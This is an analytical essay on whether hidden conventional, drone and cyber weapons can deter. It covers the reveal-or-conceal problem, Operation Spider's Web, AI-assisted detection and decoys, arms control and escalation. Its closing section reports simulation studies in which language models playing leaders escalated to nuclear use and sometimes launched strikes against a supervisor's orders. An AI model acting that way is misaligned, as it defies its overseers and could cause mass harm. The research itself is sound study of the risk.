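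A state can display several kinds of weapon that no single defence would stop, to show that an opponent could not defeat its force by other means. Intentions are the hardest to demonstrate. Short-range weapons kept at home look more defensive than weapons placed beside a foreign airfield, but a government can change its intentions more quickly than it can move the weapons.

Several small doubts can together stop a hidden threat from deterring. In the earlier example, the conventional threat deterred only if the chance of retaliation was above 50 per cent. Suppose the aggressor is sure that the victim would want to retaliate, so that retaliation depends on four other conditions: the force exists, it would work if it exists, the aggressor could not find it if it works, and the aggressor could not otherwise defeat it if it stays hidden. If the aggressor is 90 per cent confident of each, the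 overall chance is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, and the threat deters. At 80 per cent confidence in each, the overall chance falls to 41 per cent and the threat fails.

Deterrence also depends on what the opponent believes about the hidden force's intentions. An opponent that expects to be attacked whatever it does gains nothing by holding back, even if it is sure the weapons work.

### Why states keep some weapons secret

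A capability deters only if the opponent knows about it, but revealing it may help the opponent defeat it. Strategists call this the reveal-or-conceal problem. The standard illustration comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that would destroy all life on Earth after a nuclear attack on the country. The Soviets have not yet told anyone about the machine when a rogue American general orders an attack.

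Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) write in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that "secret capabilities cannot deter." They argue that nuclear weapons deter so well partly because their owners can show them without weakening them. Most weapons become less effective once an enemy has studied them, but knowing a great deal about an intercontinental missile hardly helps a country stop it. Even the Soviet Union, one of the most secretive states in the world, drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases.

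Cyber weapons are difficult to use as a deterrent because revealing them can make them useless. Suppose one government tells another that it can switch off the other's air defences. If it gives no details, the threat sounds like a bluff, but if it gives enough to be convincing, the other side's engineers know what to repair. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much better for winning a war than for deterring one.

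A hidden cyber threat may still deter in some cases. A state known for its skill at hacking may make others generally more cautious, even if it never says what it could do. An attacker could also safely reveal a device planted in hardware if the victim could not remove it in time. If AI can build replacement exploits quickly, a state might be able to use one up as a demonstration, though an opponent with similar models might doubt that the next would work.

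Green and Long suggest that whether to reveal a capability depends partly on how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a secret programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had strong reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept this radio traffic was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

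Whether a hidden threat can deter also depends on whether the owner can reveal what a weapon does while deceiving the adversary about how it works. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth was real while feeding them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. Holmes likewise recommends that a military show it can hit a ship from a given distance but hide the technical data.

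Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that, in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary could counter it. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken's reasons for revealing a weapon include provoking rivals into spending money on defences against something they only partly understand. That is a sensible way to compete but a poor way to build a stable balance, because the rival's spending may produce new weapons too.

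In 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, described the policy this way: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Mutually assured debilitation needs many of the same weapons for both purposes. Its missiles could be revealed, with only their positions hidden. Its cyberattacks would mostly have to stay secret, so an opponent deciding whether to attack would have little reason to take them into account. Deterrence would then depend on missiles and drones alone, which would have to do enough damage without cyberattacks.

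Secret cyber weapons can also make war more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay worry about a state that has secretly disabled part of an enemy's nuclear command system. The state cannot reveal this without losing its advantage, so the enemy keeps making threats it can no longer carry out. In a contest of mutual debilitation, both sides might have broken into each other's networks, and each could then believe it had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. At least one would be wrong, but neither could correct the other without giving away its secret.

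### A submarine, a software flaw and a cache of drones

Missile submarines largely avoid the reveal-or-conceal problem because a country can reveal that it has them without revealing where they are. Anyone with satellite photographs can see submarines under construction and in port. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 Russian missile submarines with 208 launch tubes and assumes that about two are in for maintenance at any time. An American planner can therefore estimate how many missiles might be at sea without knowing where to aim. Russia can also test-fire a missile from one submarine to show that the others probably work.

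An attacker who threatens to exploit a software flaw can rarely prove that the flaw exists and keep it hidden for long, because the evidence that would convince the victim usually also lets the victim fix it.

A cache of drones falls between them. The owner can show the public a drone, fly it at a target and announce that it has hidden 5,000 like it. The announcement would not reveal where the drones are, but it would prompt the opponent to search trucks and warehouses, shelter its aircraft and hang nets over its radars. The owner also cannot easily prove that it has 5,000 drones rather than 50.

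| What the opponent must believe | Missile submarine | Secret software flaw | Hidden drone cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Visible in the shipyard and in port | Hard to prove without disclosing the flaw | Owner can show similar drones, but not easily the number hidden |
| It will work | Missile tests | A demonstration may use it up | Tests of the same model, though not after years in storage |
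| The opponent cannot locate it | Long record of patrols | Opponent does not know which system to search | Depends on every hiding place staying secret |
| The opponent cannot otherwise defeat it | Missile defences are too weak | A patch may be enough | Shelters, nets and jamming may help |
| It is for retaliation | Plausible if other forces are also built to survive | Access looks the same before either kind of attack | Plausible at home, much less so beside a foreign base |

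Drone caches have one advantage over submarines in that a state can have many more of them. If Russia loses one submarine, it may lose 16 missiles, while a state that loses one cache may lose only a few dozen cheap drones. The advantage disappears if the caches have something in common, such as a haulage company, a radio frequency or an agent who knows all the addresses.

### Operation Spider's Web

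On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones hidden inside Russia. According to OPB's *Ukraine destroys Russian bombers with shocking barrage of drones* (2025), Ukraine's Security Service spent about 18 months preparing the operation. Its agents packed the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, smuggled them onto trucks, and hired Russian drivers, who apparently knew nothing about the cargo, to take them deep into the country. Near the bases the roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Pilots in Ukraine steered them, reportedly over Russia's mobile phone network, with AI to help if the connection failed.

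Ukraine said it had used 117 drones against four bases. A truck meant for a fifth base, in the Russian Far East, caught fire before launching any drones. The farthest base hit was Belaya in Siberia, some 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine, where one truck had stopped about seven kilometres from the runway.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. President Zelensky told reporters that the drones had struck 41 aircraft and damaged half of them beyond repair, according to Daily Sabah. Two American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official estimated that 40 were damaged, of which at least 10 to 13 were destroyed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Moscow acknowledged only several, according to *Ukraine’s drone attack on Russian warplanes was a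 serious blow*, on the website of the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center. A year later, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* reported that seven Tu-95 bombers were believed lost and 45 remained.

Outside estimates roughly agree that Ukraine destroyed about a dozen aircraft or slightly fewer. This is a remarkable result for drones that each carried about three kilograms of explosive, and Russia no longer makes Tu-95s. But the attack did not disarm Russia's bomber force. Governments also could not agree on the damage even after examining the wreckage by satellite, which shows how hard it would be to convince an opponent that a hidden force works.

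The attack came close to meeting two of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 doctrine: disruption of Russia's nuclear retaliation, and a massed air attack across its border. It fell short of the first because Russia could still retaliate with missiles in silos and submarines. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but bomber bases hold only about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads. The attack didn't meet the second condition because the drones crossed the border as cargo and took off inside Russia. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match the doctrine.

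President Putin told President Trump by phone that Moscow would have to respond, StratNews Global reported. Russia's response was conventional and included the heavy bombardment of Kyiv. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for years, however, so nobody can say how much of this it would have done anyway. It also moved many of its bombers to more distant bases.

Operation Spider's Web is the best evidence that hidden drones can reach and destroy valuable military targets, but it does not show that they can deter. Russia did not know about the drones before 1 June, so they could not have influenced its decisions. Ukraine wanted to destroy the bombers that were firing missiles at its cities, and secrecy served that purpose. If Ukraine had announced in May that it had drones waiting near Russian airfields, Putin might have worried, but Russia could have searched lorries, guarded the roads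 and moved the aircraft, which would probably have ruined the operation.

There is little sign that the attack deterred Russia afterwards, even though it showed what Ukraine could do. Within a week, Ukraine's air force reported that Russian bombers were firing cruise missiles at the country again. One American official who spoke to Reuters feared that the attack would make Moscow's demands in peace talks much more severe. But this is a hard test for any deterrent, because the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war. A rival at peace would have more to lose, so a similar attack might be more likely to deter it.

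### Whether AI helps the finder or the hider

The Strategist relies on AI both to find an enemy's forces and to hide a state's own, so it matters which task AI improves more.

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argued in June 2026 that AI could make submarines and missile trucks much easier to find. They have been safe largely because searching for them costs so much. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake in some conditions, and satellites with lasers might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. The same radar satellites could track missile trucks on land. No country has enough of these satellites and drones, but Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s.

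The accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, support only part of this. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, their costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to make manufacturing and parts much cheaper, which Pimpale thinks it can. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, may cost more than $100,000 although its parts cost only a few thousand.

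The wider argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the cost of stopping a missile to $100,000, the defender gains the advantage. The same reasoning applies to hidden drones, where the advantage depends on whether adding another cache costs less than finding it.

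In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accepts that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but thinks the side with better AI would adapt faster. The study estimates that a state with a large enough lead could acquire a disarming capability in two to five years. It also notes that Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker can find them easily. A surprise attacker would therefore have to search only for the few submarines at sea. The drones that The Strategist proposes would avoid this weakness by staying hidden all year.

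Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are much more sceptical. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), they argue that AI can combine data from thousands of sensors but cannot change the physics of the sea. Seawater blocks most radar and radio signals, sound bends and scatters in it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An attacker would have to find every submarine at once, and the defender could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys.

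Hiding on land can be even simpler. A state can hang nets over roads, drive its launchers at night, build dummy vehicles or buy faster trucks. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and nobody could test the attack beforehand. If even 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, the retaliation would still be terrible.

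Edward Geist goes further and thinks AI could help the hider, an idea Perry World House sums up as a "fog of war machine".

An invented example shows how effective decoys can be. A country has 100 launchers on roads that also carry 2,000 similar-looking lorries. The enemy's AI recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the lorries for launchers, so it reports 95 launchers and 100 lorries, and about half of its targets are real. The defender then adds 400 decoys that each have an 80 per cent chance of fooling the AI. The AI now reports 515 targets, of which only 18 per cent are real. Reducing its error rate on lorries to 1 per cent would remove only 80 false targets. To remove many more, the enemy would have to make the AI better at recognising decoys, and the defender could use its own AI to design decoys that are harder to recognise.

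Geist and the two Carnegie researchers probably have the better argument about nuclear weapons, at least for the next several years. But their argument depends largely on how few weapons need to survive. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses one submarine has failed. A conventional strike force needs far more survivors. The state in the earlier example had 1,600 missiles and needed 800 to carry out its threat. An enemy that destroyed 60 per cent would leave 640, which is too few, so it could succeed with AI that was far from perfect.

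An attacker might be more willing to gamble on a strike against hidden conventional missiles than on one against a nuclear arsenal. If the strike failed, it might lose some airfields, rather than the several cities it could lose to surviving nuclear weapons. Armies can also practise finding trucks and drones in smaller wars, although nobody can rehearse a whole disarming strike.

Deception can also weaken deterrence. Decoys make launchers harder to count as well as harder to find. An opponent who sees 500 suspicious vehicles cannot tell whether 100 are real or only 10. It may assume the worst, which helps a weak state look strong, or decide that most of the threat is fake. Hiding places and decoys are most useful when the opponent has some other reason to believe the claimed number of launchers.

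The hider may not know that the balance has changed, either. Winter-Levy observes that a state could adopt AI almost invisibly for analysing intelligence, because it might use the satellites and photographs it already has. Pimpale points out in a longer study that a finder must also choose whether to reveal what it can find. If it does, the opponent may give in without a fight, but will also start moving and disguising its launchers. If it stays silent, it keeps the advantage for an attack. A government could therefore go on trusting its hidden drones for years after a rival had found them, just as Soviet leaders trusted their submarines. The danger is greatest if AI improves faster than armies can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could open windows of vulnerability.

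### Why hidden weapons look like preparation for an attack

Small drones are cheap and easy to hide, but they must be launched close to the target, which usually means inside the opponent's country. The quadcopters in Operation Spider's Web, for example, could not have flown from Ukraine to Siberia. Small drones are therefore badly suited to a threat that is supposed to reassure the opponent.

Suppose Chinese police found 40 armed drones in a warehouse near an air base and traced them to the United States. Washington could say it would use them only if China attacked first, but it would have hidden them in the same place if it had been planning to destroy the aircraft on the ground. The Chinese government would also have to wonder how many other warehouses there were. In 1962 the Soviet Union said its missiles in Cuba were for the island's defence, but it had brought them there secretly,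 and their discovery led to one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War.

Recent attacks with hidden drones would not help Washington's case. Less than two weeks after Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, Israel reportedly opened its attack on Iran's air defences and missile launchers with drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. Both countries used hidden drones to start an operation by surprise, and neither had announced them beforehand as a deterrent.

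A cache that deters also has to stay hidden much longer than one meant for a single attack. If the opponent has a 2 per cent chance of finding any given cache each month, 89 per cent should stay hidden for six months, but only 30 per cent for five years. The owner could keep replacing them, but every delivery is another chance for someone to notice. If the opponent found one, the owner might feel an especially strong temptation to strike first, using the others before the police reached them.

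Hiding weapons among ordinary goods also endangers civilians. After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from lorries in June 2025, Russia had good reason to treat any lorry near an air base as a possible weapon. It charged four of the drivers with terrorism, and a Moscow court released them only in September 2026, for lack of evidence. In a crisis, soldiers with minutes to decide might simply shoot at lorries.

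A state can avoid most of these problems by hiding longer-range drones and missiles on its own territory. These give more warning because they have farther to fly, and an opponent who discovers them would not be discovering an intrusion into its territory. They cost more, and their larger size makes them easier to find. A state could still use them to start a war, but no more easily than other missiles of the same range. If mutually assured debilitation includes a hidden retaliatory force, it would be much better for each state to hide that force on its own territory.

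### Counting weapons that the owner has hidden

An arms control agreement could, in principle, aid deterrence by confirming that a hidden force exists and is no larger than its owner says. Inspectors would need a way to count the weapons without learning how to target them.

American planners worked out a way to let the Soviet Union count nuclear missiles without learning where they were. Under a plan that President Carter approved in 1979, the United States would have moved 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile. It could have opened the roofs of a group of shelters from time to time, so that Soviet satellites could see that only one held a missile, then closed them and moved the missile again. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981, after strong opposition in Nevada and Utah, where the shelters would have been built.

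Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the shelters. If a state had hidden an extra missile in one group of shelters out of every ten, and inspectors chose 20 groups at random from a large number, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. But sampling would catch only cheating inside the declared shelters. Spare MX missiles would have been hard to keep elsewhere because each weighed nearly 90 tonnes and needed special vehicles, but a state could keep a spare drone in a garage.

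Estimates quickly become less certain when weapons are small and their launchers have other uses, as with Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so analysts cannot tell from photographs how many nuclear warheads are assigned to them. For several years, the US government estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 such warheads. Kristensen and colleagues also expect estimates of the larger weapons to become less reliable. Russia stopped sharing treaty data after September 2022, and New START expired in February 2026. If experts with satellite images and decades of practice have this much trouble counting nuclear weapons, they would have far more trouble counting drones that look like civilian ones.

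Software is even harder to verify, because inspectors cannot count copies of a program, and showing them a secret flaw would give it away. In *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2017) notes that many governments cite the difficulty of verification and the speed of technological change as arguments against rules for cyber conflict.

States could still reach some useful agreements without counting every weapon. They could ban weapons caches on each other's territory, which would not require a count because none would be allowed. Each side would have to rely on its own police and intelligence services to detect cheating, but any cache they found would clearly be a violation. States could also declare their longer-range missiles and allow inspections of factories, where weapons are harder to hide than after delivery.

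Even this would depend on both sides having something to gain. Pimpale argues that arms control has worked only when it imposed similar burdens on each side, and that a state with a large lead in AI would have no reason to sign a treaty that protected only its weaker rival. It would be hard to persuade a state that could already find most of its opponent's missiles and was confident that its own could not be found.

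## Does a more usable threat make war more likely?

Conventional and cyber weapons may deter small attacks well because an opponent can easily imagine a government using them, but that government may also find it easier to start a war with them. The Strategist concedes that its proposal could lower the threshold for conflict, meaning the level of provocation or expected gain at which a government is willing to use force. It does not estimate how far the threshold would fall, although the sixth premise of its argument depends on this.

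A lower threshold for starting conflicts would not necessarily mean more deaths, because governments might start more fights but let fewer of them grow into large wars. Willingness to start a conflict and willingness to escalate one are therefore separate questions, and the experiments on them suggest different conclusions.

### Why the threshold might fall

The simplest reason a more usable threat might make war more likely is that it reduces what an attacker expects to lose. Suppose that a government would lose 15 units by invading a neighbour with an ordinary army, and that precise missiles and cyberattacks would cut this loss to 6. Any prize worth between 6 and 15 units would then become worth a war. But if the neighbour has the same weapons, the attacker must also expect retaliation. In the earlier example of a border district, the expected loss from conventional retaliation was 12,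 which would bring the attacker's total loss to 18, more than the original 15. Mutually assured debilitation could therefore make war less likely between two states with such arsenals, while making either more likely to attack a country without one.

Another reason is that drones and missiles put fewer of the attacker's troops at risk. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies which found that American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes this as moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they suffer less of the harm. The effect should be strong when a powerful state sends a few drones over a weak one, but weaker in a war of debilitation, because the enemy's missiles would hit the attacker's bases and kill the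 people working there.

The legal and political limits on cyberattacks are also much less clear than those on nuclear weapons. No treaty bans cyber weapons, and lawyers disagree about when using one is an act of war. According to *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), the usual view is that a victim can claim a right of self-defence only if a cyberattack causes physical effects. The updated Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to how international law applies in cyberspace, suggests that severe disruption of infrastructure might also be enough. If one state shut down another's air-defence network for an hour without breaking anything, it might believe it had not committed an act of war, while its victim prepared for an invasion. A nuclear explosion would not cause this confusion. But the ambiguity can also help keep the peace, because it gives a victim that does not want a war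 an excuse not to treat the attack as an act of war.

Finally, machines may act before anyone has time to think. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites Paul Scharre's warning that algorithms could outpace human deliberation, and James Johnson's warning that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could disrupt the careful signals on which deterrence depends. For example, a patrol drone might drift across a border and an automated air-defence battery might shoot it down. If the drone's owner had programmed its missiles to fire at any battery that attacks its aircraft, they could do so within a minute. The two countries would then be exchanging fire over a navigation error before either government had made a decision.

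*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of the players' autonomous systems similarly led to unintended escalation. The wargame shows that the problem is plausible but not how often it would arise.

Lower costs, safer troops and unclear lines affect what a leader chooses to do, so a cautious leader can resist them. Caution in a crisis helps little when machines act faster than leaders can respond, because somebody made the important decision months earlier, when they set what the machines may do by themselves.

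### What nuclear weapons do to small wars

If two countries can destroy each other, each may be confident that the other will not risk all-out war. A small attack, such as a border raid, can then look safer, because the victim will hesitate to respond in a way that might end in nuclear war. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this stability–instability paradox in 1965. Sauer's examples include the fighting in Kashmir and the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union.

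The paradox holds only if leaders believe a small war will stay small. If they think a skirmish could escalate into nuclear war, fear of that should discourage skirmishes too. Nuclear weapons can therefore increase or reduce the number of small wars, depending on how confident leaders are that they can limit the fighting.

Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the strongest deterrent to large wars. Its effect on small wars is harder to predict. In the 1999 fighting in Kashmir, India drove the Pakistani forces out but kept its army on its own side of the line that divides the territory, perhaps partly because Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Without that danger, India would have been freer to invade. Pakistan might have foreseen this and not sent its forces in, or it might have sent them anyway and started a much larger war.

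Mutually assured debilitation could also create a milder version of the paradox. If each side could paralyse the other's armed forces, neither would want an all-out exchange, so each might conclude that a drone strike or a brief cyberattack was safe. Sauer would answer that a government can also use a few conventional weapons in proportion to a small attack. This is a good argument for a force that can fire five missiles at an airfield and then stop, but a poor one for a disarming strike, which is meant to paralyse the enemy's forces all at once. Threatening a disarming strike over a border district might be more believable than a nuclear threat, but the strike would still be far out of proportion.

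### Quinlan's choice

Michael Quinlan, a British defence strategist, said in 1996 that a world with nuclear weapons and no major war was better than one with major war and no nuclear weapons. Sauer calls this a false choice, pointing to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. He adds that a failure of conventional deterrence would do limited damage by comparison, with a negligible risk of destroying civilisation.

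Sauer is right that nuclear weapons have not abolished major war, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and neither do Israel's enemies. Quinlan's remark is more convincing if it concerns wars between great powers on the scale of those that began in 1914 and 1939. There have been none since 1945. Sauer may be right that nuclear weapons are not the reason, but he cannot be sure that such wars would remain as rare without them.

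The choice depends on how often each kind of war would happen and how many people it would kill. The table compares four possible centuries, using numbers invented for illustration. A small war kills 50,000 people, a major war kills 20 million unless the table gives another figure, and a nuclear war kills 500 million. A figure of 0.2 major wars means a one-in-five chance of a major war during the century. Even without nuclear weapons, there is a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, because states might rebuild their bombs.

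| World | Small wars | Major wars | Chance of nuclear war | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, high risk | 20 | 0.2 | 10% | 55 million |
| Nuclear weapons, low risk | 20 | 0.2 | 2% | 15 million |
| No nuclear weapons | 30 | 1 | 1% | 26.5 million |
| No nuclear weapons, less deadly major wars | 30 | 5, killing 2 million each | 1% | 16.5 million |

In the top row, small wars account for 1 million expected deaths, major wars for 4 million and nuclear war for 50 million. Abolishing nuclear weapons would more than halve the total, even though major wars would become five times as common. If the chance of nuclear war is only 2 per cent, however, Quinlan is right and abolition would increase expected deaths. Expected deaths are the same with or without nuclear weapons when that chance is about 4.3 per cent. Nobody can tell from history whether the real risk is above or below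 that figure, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war.

The estimate of how bad a nuclear war would be matters just as much. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people instead of 500 million, the low-risk nuclear world would have 105 million expected deaths, compared with 71.5 million in the world without nuclear weapons. Anyone who thinks a nuclear war could end civilisation should therefore accept many more conventional wars to avoid even a small chance of one.

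The bottom row is closest to what The Strategist hopes for. It has 25 times as many major wars as a world with nuclear weapons, but each is a tenth as deadly as an ordinary one, so together they kill 10 million people. This assumes that a war of debilitation ends once the armies are paralysed. If one in four grew into an ordinary major war that killed 20 million, total expected deaths over the century would rise from 16.5 million to 39 million. On these numbers, keeping wars limited matters more than preventing a few extra ones.

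### Starting a fight and escalating one

People seem more willing to use conventional and cyber weapons than nuclear ones. Allison and colleagues surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about hypothetical military strikes, randomly varying the weapon, its effectiveness and the number of civilians it would kill. Respondents favoured cyberattacks most, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they liked even when one they disliked would have been more effective or killed fewer people.

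This supports the fear of a lower threshold, since mutually assured debilitation would rely on the two kinds of weapon that the public dislikes least. But expected civilian deaths affected people's answers more than anything else. The public might therefore support a strike on a remote missile store and still oppose one on a city's electricity supply. The survey also measured approval among ordinary Americans, while presidents have to consider retaliation and other consequences that a respondent can ignore.

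Lin-Greenberg studied how military planners respond once shooting has started. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams, which played American planning staffs in a crisis between two invented countries. Dakastan, an American ally, was in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia, which had just shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

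All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes on Katunia, but none of the four teams that had lost a drone did. The drone teams recommended measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and moving later flights away from the border. They all worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation.

Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also reports that a survey experiment on military officers supported the finding.

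Some real cases look similar. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million American drone. President Trump explained, "We had nobody in the drone", and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

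In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. If the same were true of mutually assured debilitation, wars might be more common but mostly stay limited, as in the bottom row of the table.

But Lin-Greenberg's experiment compared the loss of a drone with the loss of an aircraft and its crew of four. In a disarming strike, drones and missiles would hit headquarters and bases full of people, killing perhaps hundreds or thousands. For the victim, this would be much more like losing the crewed aircraft. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect restraint when two countries shoot down each other's drones over a disputed border, but almost no reason to expect it after a disarming strike.

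Cyberattacks also seem to provoke less retaliation than physical ones. In an experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described on the political science site Good Authority, almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market read about an attack on the country's critical infrastructure. Some read about a cyberattack, others about air strikes or a nuclear attack, and the consequences were either mild or severe. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear attack. *Responding to Uncertainty* likewise summarises Kreps and Schneider's 2019 article as finding that people are less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

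Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may not yet be able to imagine a cyberattack as terrible as the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, the difference might disappear after the first cyberattack that killed thousands. Even the 42 per cent in the experiment is a lot of support for bombing another country, so a government could not assume that a deadly cyberattack would go unpunished.

This restraint makes escalation less likely, but it also weakens deterrence. A government has less reason to refrain from disabling a rival's power stations if it expects a milder response than it would face for bombing them. Supporters of mutually assured debilitation cannot assume both that victims will show restraint, which keeps wars small, and that they will be certain to retaliate, which deters attacks. They could expect restraint after minor attacks and retaliation after major ones, but each side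 would then have to know where the other drew the line, which is especially difficult with cyberattacks.

Confidence in secret cyber weapons may be more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players that varied whether a team could attack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons for fear of losing control of them, but they were more inclined to delegate or automate the decision to launch. The greater danger came from teams that had a way into the rival's system, because they trusted that access too much and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. This result fits Gartzke and Lindsay's warning about secret access to an enemy's command system.

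Whether cyber weapons cause escalation also depends on the state of relations between the two countries. Healey and Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that in calm periods a cyberattack can relieve pressure by letting a government respond to an insult without killing anyone, but in an acute crisis the same attack may look like the opening of a war and help to start one. Most of what governments have learned about cyber conflict comes from calmer periods. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) pointed out that nobody had any experience of using cyber weapons in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

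### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested AI systems as leaders of imaginary countries. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military or foreign-policy decisions in simulations that involved cyberattacks and invasions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took extreme actions, such as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but in a later study of 12 newer ones, better reasoning did not solve the problem, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

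Payne ran a more elaborate simulation, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, the simulation had randomly made a model's choice more extreme to represent an accident. No model made a concession, however badly it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

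The games also suggest that credible threats do not always keep the peace. When Claude Sonnet 4 played against itself, each side found the other highly credible, but the game went nuclear on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. GPT-5.2 was also highly credible when it played against itself, but that game lasted 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played only one game, so this is weak evidence that credibility can encourage aggression as well as restraint.

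Deadlines had a much clearer effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If the deadline explains much of it, such models may be dangerous to use in a war of debilitation, because an attack that could disable an army within minutes would put every decision under a deadline.

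Other studies have produced very different results. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical choices chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a game where only one country had nuclear weapons and could win immediately by launching them. Some of the models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Because their recommendations varied with the language used, they are a poor guide to what any government would do.

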